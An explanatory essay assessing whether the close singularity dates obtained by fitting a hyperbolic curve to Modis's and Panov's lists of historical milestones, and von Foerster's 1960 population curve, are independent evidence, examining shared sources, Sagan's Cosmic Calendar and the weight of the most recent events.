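# Do agreeing singularity dates from different lists of historical milestones count as independent evidence?

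## How a singularity date is derived from a list of past events

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment, usually placed a few decades ahead, when change becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what follows. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Many forecasters estimate its date from the progress of computers, while others use history. They list the major turning points of the past, from the first stars or the first living cells to the Internet, notice that the gaps between them keep getting shorter, and calculate when the gaps would shrink to zero.

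In the early 2000s, a physicist in Geneva and another in Moscow each compiled a list of this kind. Under the same curve, the two lists give the years 2029 and 2027, a match people often cite as confirmation. Whether it confirms much depends on how each result could have gone wrong, which is easier to see after working through the arithmetic by hand.

### The lists

A milestone list gives dates for the events that its compiler considers the major turning points of cosmic, biological and human history. A well-known early example is the Cosmic Calendar, which the astronomer Carl Sagan published in 1977. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses it to illustrate the acceleration such lists display, with cells with a nucleus, vertebrates, mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens* appearing at ever shorter intervals.

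In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists, including his own and Sagan's, and grouped their 302 dates into 28 clusters, called the canonical milestones. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. A shorter version of the paper appeared in the magazine *The Futurist* in 2003. Modis assumed that all 28 milestones are about equally important, and he defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If that product is the same for every event, the complexity added is inversely proportional to the gap that follows. The calculation therefore depends only on the dates, whether a milestone is the invention of writing or the first flowering plant.

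The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the canonical milestones to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where they appear in the first chapter as one of several charts of acceleration. He derived his singularity date of about 2045 from projections of computing capacity, not from the milestones. The section "Setting a Date for the Singularity" is in his third chapter, on computing capacity, and the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) bases the date on the falling price of hardware. Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s, a year's production of computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The distinction is easy to miss because, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes, he places basic chemistry, life, brains, technology and the singularity on one continuous curve.

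In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. He offers the list as a hypothesis because no exact method exists for selecting such events. He calculates an endpoint of 2004, give or take 15 years.

The two dates that people compare both come from *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018). Korotayev fitted the same curve to two lists that others had compiled. One was the canonical milestones as Kurzweil had printed them, without the Big Bang. The other was a Russian version of Panov's list with one more event at the end.

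| List and who fitted it | Span | Events | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical milestones, Modis | Big Bang to about 1995 | 28 | about 2026 if gaps keep shrinking at a constant ratio; he prefers a curve that peaked around 1990 |
| Canonical milestones, Kurzweil | Milky Way to about 1995 | 27 | 2045, from computing hardware and not from the list |
| Canonical milestones, Korotayev | Milky Way to about 1995 | 27 | 2029 |
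| Biospheric revolutions, Panov | origin of life to 1950 | 19 | 2004 ± 15 |
| Biospheric revolutions, Korotayev | origin of life to 1991 | 20 | 2027 |

Modis does not believe in a singularity. He fitted two curves to his milestones and thought the better one was a logistic curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows down.

### The hyperbolic law

Korotayev's first step is to turn gaps into rates. He divides one year by the number of years until the next event, so a gap of a century becomes a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. He then fits the hyperbolic law:

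rate = C / (t* − t)

Here t is the calendar year, t* is the singularity date, and C is a constant, which is close to 2 for both lists. The rate at any time is therefore C divided by the number of years left until t*. Korotayev finds t* by least squares, choosing the year that brings the curve closest to the points.

With C rounded to 2 and t* set at 2029, the formula gives a rate of 2/200 milestones per year, or one per century, for 1829, when 200 years remained. For the year 29 it gives one per thousand years, and for two million years ago, about one per million years. The rate rises tenfold each time the distance to t* falls by a factor of ten.

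An exponential curve, unlike a hyperbolic one, stays finite at every date, although people often call any accelerating growth "exponential". If the rate of milestones doubled every 50 years, it would be about a thousand times higher after 500 years and vastly higher after 5,000, but still finite. Under the hyperbolic law, the doubling time shrinks, because the rate doubles whenever the time remaining until t* halves. Starting 200 years before t*, the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12½. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 200 years, and at t* the formula involves division by zero.

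When the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises also doubles in exponential growth but quadruples in hyperbolic growth. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential, since exponential growth has no singularity. Modis also calls his fit exponential, but he plots his events against their number in the sequence rather than calendar time. An exponential in event number means that each gap is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, which is hyperbolic growth in calendar time.

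Hardly anyone in this literature expects a rate to actually become infinite. Panov and colleagues reason that since the speed of evolution would formally become infinite at t*, the point is unattainable and the pattern has to change before then. Korotayev reads t* as a sign that the acceleration is giving way to a slowdown. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, note that real events come one at a time. When they ran their model of the canonical milestones forward in steps, it produced a next event around 2045 and another around 2065, past the date at which the rate becomes infinite in the smooth version of the same model. So t* is a parameter of a curve, and the passing of a predicted date, like Panov's 2004, does not by itself prove its author wrong. Two fitted curves can still give similar or different values of t*, whatever one thinks will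 happen at that date.

### Gaps that shrink by a constant factor

There is a shortcut that needs no curve fitting. Suppose each gap equals the one before it divided by a constant q, where q is greater than 1. Then the time left after the last event is

time left = last gap / (q − 1)

The future gaps are the last gap divided by q, q², q³ and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their total is finite.

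Suppose a made-up list has events in 1800, 1880, 1920 and 1940. The gaps are 80, 40 and 20 years, so they shrink by a factor q of 2. The time left after the last event is 20 / (2 − 1) = 20 years, which puts the singularity in 1960. The next events would fall in 1950, 1955 and mid-1957, getting closer to 1960 without reaching it. If the gaps shrank by a factor of 3 and the last gap were still 20 years, the time left would be 20 / (3 − 1) = 10 years, and the singularity date would be 1950.

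Panov applies this rule by writing the date of the nth event as tₙ = t* − T/aⁿ, where T is the length of the whole period and a corresponds to q. His best fit is a = 2.67 ± 0.15. The rule and the hyperbolic law describe the same pattern. If we calculate the rate at each event from the gap that follows it, C equals q/(q − 1), so a C of 2 corresponds to gaps that halve each time.

In Modis's exponential fit, each wait between milestones is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.1. The fit predicts waits of 13.4, 6.3, 3 and 1.4 years, and so on, which add up to less than 26 years. Counting from 2000, he arrived at 2026. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, uses the same fit but counts from the last milestone, around 1995. This dates the next five milestones to 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, so the series ends by about 2021.

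### Which events fix the date

Most of the events in a list that covers billions of years provide almost no evidence about the singularity date, t*.

If t* is the present, the time remaining at each event is the event's age. Moving t* 20 years later increases the time remaining from 10,000 to 10,020 years for an event 10,000 years old, a change of 0.2%, and from 50 to 70 years for an event 50 years old, a change of 40%. For the origin of life, the change is negligible. The fit works on proportions (in effect, on a logarithmic scale), so the agricultural revolution fits curves ending in 2010, 2030 and 2050 about equally well, and only the last few events can be used to distinguish between them.

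The older events show whether the gaps shrink by a steady factor, q, and how large q is. The size of q affects the date. If the last gap is 45 years, a q of 2 puts the singularity 45 years after the last event, while Panov's 2.67 puts it 27 years after. Once q is roughly known, the older events add little more to the estimate of the date.

The shortcut illustrates this imbalance. The last two canonical milestones date from about 1950 (nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA) and about 1995 (the Internet and the genome). With q set at 2, they give a singularity date of 2040. Moving the Internet milestone to 2000 changes the result to 2050, because each year added to the last date adds two years to the result. If that milestone is left out, the last gap runs from 1900 to 1950 and the result is 2000. A least-squares fit over the whole list reduces the effect of any single gap, but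 events that carry no information about t* still don't help determine it.

Modis reports that dropping the first two milestones, the Big Bang and the Milky Way, would change his curves only imperceptibly, and that dropping everything before the first humans would not change the fit significantly. Panov likewise remarks that each of his dates could safely move by up to 30% of its age. That allowance is 1.2 billion years for the origin of life. For the information revolution, which was 55 years old when he published, it is about 16 years, roughly the same as his whole margin of error for t*.

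Bellina and colleagues calculate the singularity date, t*, by taking one late event, dividing the gap that follows it by a slope fitted to the rest of the list, and adding the result to the event's date. Earlier events affect t* only through the slope. For the canonical milestones, the gap is 45 years and the slope 0.513, which puts t* about 88 years after the event, at 2058 ± 18. For Panov's list, the gap is 40 years and the slope 0.608, which puts t* about 66 years after 1950, at 2016 ± 3. The first date is probably 20 years too late, because Modis counted his ages back from 2000 and Bellina and colleagues counted them from 2020, so 2038 is closer to what his list implies. They conclude that t* depends strongly on where the dataset ends. In their example, a forecaster in Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one in Napoleon's time would have put it 30 years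 ahead.

Two compilers could disagree about most of the history of life and still get nearly the same singularity date t*, if the gaps between their events shrink at a similar rate and their last few dates are close. In the versions Korotayev fitted, both lists have an event around 1950 and a final one in the 1990s.

### What it would take for two dates to be independent

Two derivations are independent when their errors are unrelated, so that knowing the error in one doesn't help you predict the error in the other. Working separately does not guarantee this. If two surveyors who have never met measure the same field with the same stretched tape, their figures will agree and both will be wrong. Agreement doesn't show independence either, because copies always agree, while good independent measurements often differ a little.

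Two milestone lists may not be independent because they share data. Both compilers may take a date from the same widely used chronology, directly or through other books that relied on it. If that chronology puts the first stone tools half a million years too late, both lists will repeat the error and agree on the date because they share a source.

Singularity dates from different lists can also depend on the same choices. Someone has to decide what counts as a turning point, how finely to divide the recent past, where to stop, and which curve to fit. Two compilers who use entirely separate sources may make the same choices out of habit or because the method seems to require them. The 2029 and 2027 dates use the same curve by design, because one person fitted it to both lists.

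A shared viewpoint is harder to notice. Modis and Panov both looked back from about the year 2000, and people living at the same time tend to find the same recent events important. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* raises this objection to the historians whose lists Kurzweil used, who were all contemporaries, and gives the example of a historian doing the same exercise in 1525. Printing reached the West around 1444, Europeans rediscovered America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. Each gap is half the one before, so if the pattern continued, the remaining gaps would add up to 24 years and history would converge around 1540. A second historian in 1525 might well have picked the same three events, even using different sources.

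Suppose someone finds one derivation, which gives a date of about 2030, mildly persuasive, and then sees a second derivation from another list that also gives about 2030. If the second list were a copy of the first, the match would have been certain in advance and should not change their confidence at all. A match within two years should raise their confidence considerably if the lists shared no data, choices or viewpoint, because it would be hard to attribute to luck. Modis's and Panov's lists are not copies, but their compilers lived at the same time and one person fitted the same curve to both, so the weight of the match depends on how much else they have in common.

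## The case that the agreement is independent confirmation

Korotayev, who calculated both dates, argues that the two lists have almost nothing in common except their result. He concluded from personal communications with both compilers that neither had known of the other's work. Modis, in Geneva, published his list in 2002. Panov first presented his at a seminar of the State Astronomical Institute in Moscow in November 2003, and did not read Modis's article until Korotayev sent it to him in March 2018. Neither had used the formula that Korotayev later fitted to both lists, so neither could have picked his events to suit it.

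### Two bibliographies without a common title

To check for a shared source, Korotayev compared the two bibliographies. Modis lists eleven sources, all in English, including books on the cosmos and on early humans, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, two university websites and a private communication from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

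Of the 30 works Panov cites, 18 are by Russian scientists, nine are Western works in Russian translation, and only three are in English. His sources include articles on Stone Age cultures from the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, a translated textbook of vertebrate palaeontology, and the 1980 paper attributing the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid.

No title appears in both bibliographies. The difference in language strengthens the case, since a Soviet encyclopedia and an American museum are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes than two American textbooks are. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both finished lists.

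Korotayev notes in a footnote that when Panov published his results in English, he added eight references in English and one in German. Four of them are articles from the *Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Some of Panov's dates also changed slightly. The Cambrian explosion, for instance, went from a range centred on 550 million years ago to a single date of 570 million. Korotayev therefore used the earlier Russian version, for "the purity of experiment".

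That was a reasonable precaution, and he disclosed it. But the choice of version also affected the result for a reason unrelated to the *Britannica*. The Russian list ends with an event missing from the English one, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Without that event, there would be no gap after 1950 and so no rate for the most recent point on the curve, and that point has a large influence on t*.

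### Two nearly identical curves

Korotayev's full formula has one more parameter than the hyperbolic law, an exponent β:

rate = C / (t* − t)^β

When β is exactly 1, this is the hyperbolic law. Korotayev estimated β from the data instead of fixing it in advance. R² measures how much of the variation in the rate the curve accounts for, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit.

| Parameter | Modis's list | Panov's list |
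|---|---|---|
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

A hundred years before t*, the curve for Modis's list gives one milestone every 49 years, and the curve for Panov's list gives one every 56. A billion years before t*, the intervals are about 520 million and 650 million years. The curves stay this close while the rate changes by a factor of about ten million.

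Korotayev had expected the two equations to be fairly similar, but how similar they were surprised him. The exponents impressed him even more than the two-year difference between the dates, because β is so close to 1 that a very simple law seems to hold over billions of years.

However, the exponents and the R² values are weaker evidence than they look. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applies the same method to the early universe, where the rate of events falls with time since the Big Bang, and gets an R² of 0.999996, which he concedes "seems too good". Each event in that series comes so much later than the one before that the gap between them nearly equals the time since the Big Bang. The rate is calculated as one divided by the gap, so it has to be close to one divided by the time since the Big Bang, whatever the events are.

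Korotayev makes this concession only for the cosmic series. In the milestone lists, the gaps are a smaller share of the time left until t*, so the effect is weaker but still present. By the dates in Modis's list, the gap after an event ranges from about a third to three quarters of the time left. These gaps are quite irregular, but the time left ranges from ten billion years to less than a hundred, so the irregularity almost disappears on a logarithmic scale and R² stays close to 1. Even if the gaps' share of the time left had gradually doubled from one end of the list to the other, the exponent β would have shifted by only about 0.04.

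Both compilers had already fitted the same pattern as Korotayev's formula in a different notation, so it also matters less than it first seems that neither had used the formula itself.

None of this explains why the two values of t* are close, since t* depends mainly on the last few events.

### Why the match persuaded Korotayev

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first came across the calculations of Panov and Modis, and he still has many complaints about how they describe, select and date their events. He began to take the lists seriously only after fitting them himself.

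If each compiler had just picked events he liked, the two lists should have different flaws and produce different curves. That they produce nearly the same curve suggests that the flaws largely cancel out and that the pattern is real. This argument requires the flaws to be unrelated, which is why Korotayev puts so much weight on the separate bibliographies.

He was not a neutral judge of the result, though. His earlier research had found hyperbolic growth in both biological and social evolution, which he says gave him some reason to expect a single hyperbolic curve for the whole series.

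In 2024, Korotayev repeated the 2018 claim of independence in nearly the same words and with the same parameters. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire also describe Panov's analysis as independent, but add that some contributors to the book they edited see no pattern at all. The historian Akop Nazaretyan went further and called the results of several researchers nearly unanimous.

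Korotayev is confident in the curve but doesn't expect a singularity. He expects a slowdown instead, mainly because world population followed a hyperbolic curve with almost the same t* until the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow, decades before the curve would have become infinite. He thinks the pace of milestones has already begun to slow in the same way, and cites studies that find slowing economic growth and technological progress.

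In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev draw a much bolder conclusion from the dates. They put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks) by 2027–2029 at close to one, and give as their reason that these years "surprisingly coincide" with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. But even if both lists were fully independent and t* were exactly right, the match would show only when a curve fitted to past events becomes infinite, not that a particular technology will arrive that year. On Korotayev's own earlier reading, the date marks a slowdown.

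### The population curve of 1960

Korotayev became more confident when he compared the two lists with a much older result. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

In the usual models, crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and are easier prey. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself and improving its living conditions. They therefore assumed that the growth rate (births minus deaths per person per year) rises with the number of people, N. If the growth rate is proportional to N, the result is a hyperbolic curve:

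N = K / (t* − t)^k

Here K is a constant, and k plays the same role as β in Korotayev's formula. Von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They eliminated any they suspected of merely repeating another, and they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The fit gave a t* of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years and a k of 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

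Deriving the date from population figures is the best candidate for a method independent of the milestone lists. Estimating how many people were alive doesn't require deciding whether the printing press mattered more than the steam engine. The sources were mostly almanacs, statistical yearbooks and encyclopedias. They include the *Britannica*, but even if a milestone list used it too, an error in its date for the first stone tools wouldn't affect the population figures.

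The data also stop much longer before the predicted date. They end in 1958, 69 years before t*, whereas the last events in the lists of Modis and Panov fall only about 35 years before the singularity dates they predict. The importance people attach to the events of the 1990s could hardly have influenced a 2027 date calculated in 1960.

On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left until t*. If t* is 2027, the growth rate in 1960, 67 years earlier, is about 1.5% a year. A t* of 2027 is therefore largely another way of stating how fast the population was growing in the middle of the twentieth century, which is measured and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

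Von Foerster and colleagues add that, with the evidence available in their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These are margins of error around 2027, whereas the similar figures from Bellina and colleagues are distances into the future. If the calculation is right, forecasters in different centuries would have converged on one date rather than each finding a singularity just ahead of their own time. But the paper doesn't show the calculation, and Charlemagne probably couldn't have obtained usable figures for the whole world.

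### How separate the population curve is

Korotayev thinks the population curve resembles the milestone curves because population growth and innovation speed each other up. Major innovations allow the Earth to support more people, and more people means more potential inventors, who bring the next innovation sooner. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If that holds, the rate of milestones is proportional to the population, and both curves must become infinite in the same year. Korotayev reports a correlation of 0.997 between the two in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020).

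A causal link of this kind would not make the evidence less independent. A thermometer and the length of a metal rod both respond to heat, yet misreading one doesn't affect the reading of the other. The correlation proves little, because any two quantities that rise steeply towards the same date will be highly correlated. The explanation also covers only the human part of the lists, not the dates of the first mammals or flowering plants.

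The two lines of evidence may be connected through Panov's sources. His bibliography includes a 1996 work by the physicist Sergei Kapitza on the hyperbolic growth of the world's population. Korotayev credits Kapitza with noticing, also in 1996, that the population multiplied by about the same factor in each major period of human history. Panov may have taken part of his division of history from a scheme that already reflected the population curve. If so, his list is less independent of the 1960 result than the different subject matter suggests. Modis's bibliography includes no such work on population growth.

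The ancient population figures are another weakness, because every number for the time of Christ is a reconstruction. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used newer data running from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the population at first grew exponentially. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, and the hyperbolic pattern began only around 1700. This conflicts with the 1960 claim that the pattern held for two thousand years, and even more with the researchers Korotayev cites who trace it back a million years or more.

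Yet Yakovenko's date for the singularity is 2030, close to the original date. The date is more robust than the law because the early population figures, like the early milestones, have little effect on it. Moving the date by 20 years changes the curve by only about 1% in the year 1, and no population estimate for the Roman period is that accurate.

### What happened after 1960

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and has fallen since. The slowdown took some time to show in the total population. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise finds that the formula worked until the 1990s. After that, the population quickly fell behind the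 formula, which gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when the actual number was under 8 billion.

Von Foerster's doomsday date passed three weeks ago. Writing for the Swiss news site watson that day, Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen*, checked the formula against United Nations data and explained why the world had not ended. Von Foerster and colleagues had never expected an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points to their paper's tongue-in-cheek tone and its closing proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the population steady. The paper's practical point was that growth of this kind had to stop, as it later did.

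So neither 13 November 2026 nor Panov's 2004 is a failed prophecy. But the slowdown is a problem for using the population curve to confirm the milestone dates. The curve gives 2027 because its data end before growth slowed. At today's growth rate of under 1% a year, the same formula would put t* more than a century away. The milestone lists run into the 1990s, well after growth slowed, and they still give 2027 and 2029. If population and milestones reflected the same process, the gap between the 1950 and 1990s milestones should already have been longer than the old pattern implied, and that gap strongly influences both dates.

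In a footnote that he repeated in 2024, Korotayev himself writes that he "would not take too seriously" such similar dates from different kinds of data, and that there is "a very high degree of coincidence here". The population date alone is uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so we would expect the dates to differ by several years even if the milestone dates were just as precise and entirely independent. The agreement between 2026.87 and Panov's 2027 is closer than the data can justify, so part of it has to be luck.

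## The view that the lists overlap but the trend is real

Korotayev's comparison of the two bibliographies cannot show how much the thirteen lists in Modis's compilation repeat one another. Modis himself is the frankest critic on that point. He thinks that change really has accelerated and that the acceleration will level off, but he rejects the idea that fifteen independent sources show it.

The number fifteen comes from a chart in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil took fifteen lists of key events and plotted each event's age against the time until the next event on the same list. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly along a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades. If fifteen scholars had each found that line independently, no single compiler's bias could explain it.

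### Modis's correction

In a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explained where the data had come from. He had collected them himself, for his articles of 2002 and 2003. He had wanted independent sources, he wrote, but "I did not succeed very well". His specific points were these:

- Two of the lists were not independent. One was Boyer's, which arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses. The remaining twelve lists had heavily biased both.
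- Some sources were weak in themselves. One was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class, and by 2006 the page had disappeared.
- Only Sagan's list ran from the Big Bang to the present with dates. Most of the others covered the period that one discipline studies, which gave different periods uneven weight.
- Kurzweil reached fifteen by adding the canonical milestones, which Modis had calculated from thirteen of the other lists.
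- Kurzweil neither checked the quality of the data nor estimated their uncertainty.

The most obvious mistake is to count the canonical milestones as a separate list. They are an average of thirteen lists, and an average will fall among those lists whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot confirm them.

In 2002, Modis described the first twelve of his thirteen lists as coming from independent sources. Boyer's was one of the twelve, although a note above it disclosed that Modis had assigned its dates. Modis also said that the other lists had influenced his own "to some extent", a milder description than the "heavily biased" of 2006. In the caption to a chart of all thirteen, he wrote that they corroborate each other.

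Twelve lists remain after excluding the average, Modis's own list and Boyer's. Two of these come from the proceedings of a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). One is a general table of the history of life, and the other is from a chapter on human origins by the palaeoanthropologist Phillip Tobias. The table ends with the first humans, 2 million years ago, and Tobias's list begins 16 million years ago, so the two can share few dates because they overlap only between those points.

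### Telling copies from ordinary agreement

Lists can also agree because their compilers are right. Eight of the thirteen put the formation of the Earth, the planets or the solar system at 4.5 or 4.6 billion years ago, because that is the age scientists have measured. Tobias, Modis and a timeline from the University of Minnesota Duluth all date the earliest stone tools to 2.6 million years ago. The Duluth timeline cites the finds at Gona and Bouri in Ethiopia. Anyone who looked up the oldest known tools around 2000 could have found that figure, so the match isn't evidence of copying.

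Unusual wording attached to an unusual date is much better evidence that two lists are not independent. Boyer's list has "First humans" at 2.6 million years ago and "Widespread use of stone tools" at 1.7 million. Sagan's list has the same two labels with the same dates. Unlike the first known tool, the widespread use of tools can't be dated by a single find, so two people working separately would be unlikely to choose that event and give it the same date.

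The dates seem to come from Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. An hour on that scale lasts about 1.7 million years. Sagan has humans appear at 10:30 p.m. on New Year's Eve, which works out at 2.6 million years ago. The date for stone tools, 1.7 million years ago, is exactly one hour before midnight. Boyer sent no dates but seems to have taken the two events from Sagan, and Modis then apparently took the dates from him too.

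The figure of 1.7 million years would be little evidence of copying without the label. Tobias gives the same date for the emergence of *Homo erectus*, and the biochemist David Nelson gives it for *Homo sapiens*, presumably meaning an earlier human species. Neither entry looks copied from Sagan's entry for stone tools.

The UCLA table also overlaps with Sagan's list in a way that Modis does not mention. The first four entries in the UCLA table are the formation of the Earth, the origin of life on Earth, the "formation of the oldest rocks known on Earth" and the "date of oldest fossils". Four consecutive entries in Sagan's list have almost the same wording. That wording is odd for a list of events, since the date of a fossil is not an event. But only the origin of life has the same date in both, 4 billion years ago. The other three are 100 to 200 million years older in the UCLA table. Perhaps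 its compiler borrowed Sagan's entries and updated them, or both lists used an earlier table, or Modis reused Sagan's wording when he typed out the UCLA list. In the first two cases, the lists share a choice of events but not most of the dates.

Modis borrowed openly for his own list. Its entry for multicellular life, with "sponges, seaweeds" in brackets and a date of a billion years ago, matches one in a University of Arizona timeline. The "earliest burial of the dead" at 100,000 years ago and the pairing of rock art with protowriting at 35,000 both match Tobias. Only Boyer's list and Modis's put the development of speech at one million years ago, and Modis dated both. Tobias, the only other compiler to include speech, puts it at 2.3 million.

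The compilers disagree widely on other events, which is good evidence that they did not all copy each other. The control of fire is 230,000 years old in the list Modis drew from *The First Humans*, a book edited by Goran Burenhult. It is 410,000 in Sagan's, a million in the astronomer Jean Heidmann's and 1.3 million in Tobias's. Dates for the first birds range from 140 million years ago (the American Museum of Natural History) to 200 million (*Britannica*). Some apparent slips also occur in only one list, such as the museum's date of only 15,000 years ago for anatomically modern humans and Heidmann's date of 40,000 years ago for the invention of writing.

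### How the cosmic calendar distorts dates

Sagan designed the calendar in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977) to make cosmic time easier to imagine, not to measure the spacing of events. He took the universe to be 15 billion years old and fitted its history into one year, so each day represents about 41 million years and each second about 475 years. He called some of the chronology "rather shaky" and said nobody would be astonished to learn, for instance, that plants had colonised the land a geological period earlier.

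Sagan's calendar has roughly one entry per day for the second half of December. When Modis converted these entries to years, he got fifteen events, from the first worms to the first hominids, spaced 38 to 50 million years apart. Ten of them follow one another at intervals of exactly 40 million years. The last ten seconds before midnight are similar, with an event every 400 or 500 years from the first dynasties of Egypt to the Renaissance. Modis remarked in 2002 that Sagan seemed to be filling time slots instead of following the spacing of the events.

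Fitting events into slots also shifts their dates. One entry gives a single date, 120 million years ago, for the Cretaceous period, the first flowers and the extinction of the dinosaurs. *Britannica* dates the extinction to 66 million years ago and the museum to 65 million. Sagan places the first dinosaurs on Christmas Eve, which converts to 290 million years ago, while both of those lists give 230 million.

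Within each row, the gaps do not shrink, so the shortcut gives no singularity date. They shrink mainly where Sagan changes units, from days to hours and minutes and then to seconds. This does not refute the acceleration, since he used smaller units where he had more to report. He explained this by saying that history must have been equally rich in other periods, but that "we have detailed records only for the very end of the cosmic year".

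Ann Druyan and Steven Soter later revised the calendar for a poster, and the changes show how strange its dates are as data. *Cosmic Calendar* uses an age of 13.7 billion years for the universe, so a minute represents 26,000 years instead of about 28,500. It still puts the settlement of Australia by seafarers at 11:58 p.m., within a few seconds of the original time. In years, the settlement has moved from about 57,000 to 52,000 years ago, only because cosmologists had changed their estimate of the age of the universe. Stone tools now appear at 10:30, where the first humans used to be, and the domestication of fire appears at 11:00.

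Druyan and Soter also corrected Sagan's date for the invention of agriculture, from about 40 seconds before midnight (19,000 years ago) to 23 seconds before midnight (about 10,000 years ago). The canonical milestones, however, still date it to 19,200 years ago. They also include the invention of zero and decimals in India, 1,440 years ago. Sagan's list includes that invention in its entry for three seconds before midnight, and none of the other twelve lists has any event between 1,900 and 700 years ago.

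Both milestones are too old to have much influence on the singularity date, t*. The gap in Sagan's list between 500 years ago and the present matters more. He notes that everything since the waning of the Middle Ages takes up little more than one second, and he apologises for leaving out the American, French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. His last entry, dated "now", combines the spread of science and technology, the means of human self-destruction and the first steps in space.

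### How many lists cover each period

The thirteen lists behind the canonical milestones cover time very unevenly. The table below shows how many lists have at least one event in each period. It leaves out Sagan's undated last entry and entries that only mark the present, such as "Us". The right-hand column also leaves out Boyer's list and Modis's own, the two that Modis says were not independent.

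| Years ago | Lists with an event in the period | Without Boyer's and Modis's |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| 5 billion to 600 million | 10 | 8 |
| 600 million to 20 million | 11 | 9 |
| 20 million to 100,000 | 13 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 200 | 5 | 3 |
| Last 200 | 2 | 0 |

The lists best cover the period in which apes and humans evolved, partly because three of them deal mainly with that subject. Those three supply 49 of the 77 dates between 20 million and 100,000 years ago.

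Modis supplied every date from the last 200 years. Boyer's list has a population explosion 200 years ago and a "remarkable understanding of nature" 100 years ago, but Modis chose those dates. The others are in Modis's own list, which he included partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

The canonical milestones end with events 225, 100, 50 and 5 years ago, which are exactly the last four dates on Modis's own list. His grouping of the 302 dates therefore changed nothing at the recent end. The last two milestones, which influence t* the most, appear in none of the other twelve lists. In 2002 Modis hoped that combining thirteen lists would greatly reduce the uncertainty, but combining them cannot reduce it where only one list has data.

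Much less evidence therefore supports the 2029 date than "thirteen lists" suggests. Many people helped establish the general slope, but Modis alone chose the recent turning points that largely determine the year. When Korotayev compares 2029 with 2027, he is mostly comparing Modis's choices with Panov's.

### The one outside list that reaches the computer age

The fourteenth list on Kurzweil's chart, from Richard Coren's *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998), is the only one besides Modis's with a separately dated event in the last 200 years. It has thirteen "critical transitions", from the Big Bang to digital computing. Modis learned of the book from a reviewer of his 2002 paper and put the list in an appendix, so it had no part in the canonical milestones. Coren's list also covers the whole range with dates, so Modis was not quite right in 2006 to say that only Sagan's does.

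The last two events in Coren's list are the development of printing in 1445 and of computing in 1945. Modis's appendix gives their ages as 695 and 195 years, counted back from 2140 according to a footnote. Counting back from the present would wrongly put the computer in the early nineteenth century. Kurzweil's chart gives the same dates as 559 and 59 years before 2004.

Coren's list supports Modis's milestone of about 1950, since both include the beginnings of electronics. But it has no event between printing and the computer, where Modis has the industrial revolution and modern physics, and it leaves out the Internet. The gaps between Coren's events shrink by an average factor of about 4.7, and the last one is 500 years. If they keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining gaps add up to 500 / (4.7 − 1), or about 135 years. That puts the singularity around 2080, counting from 1945.

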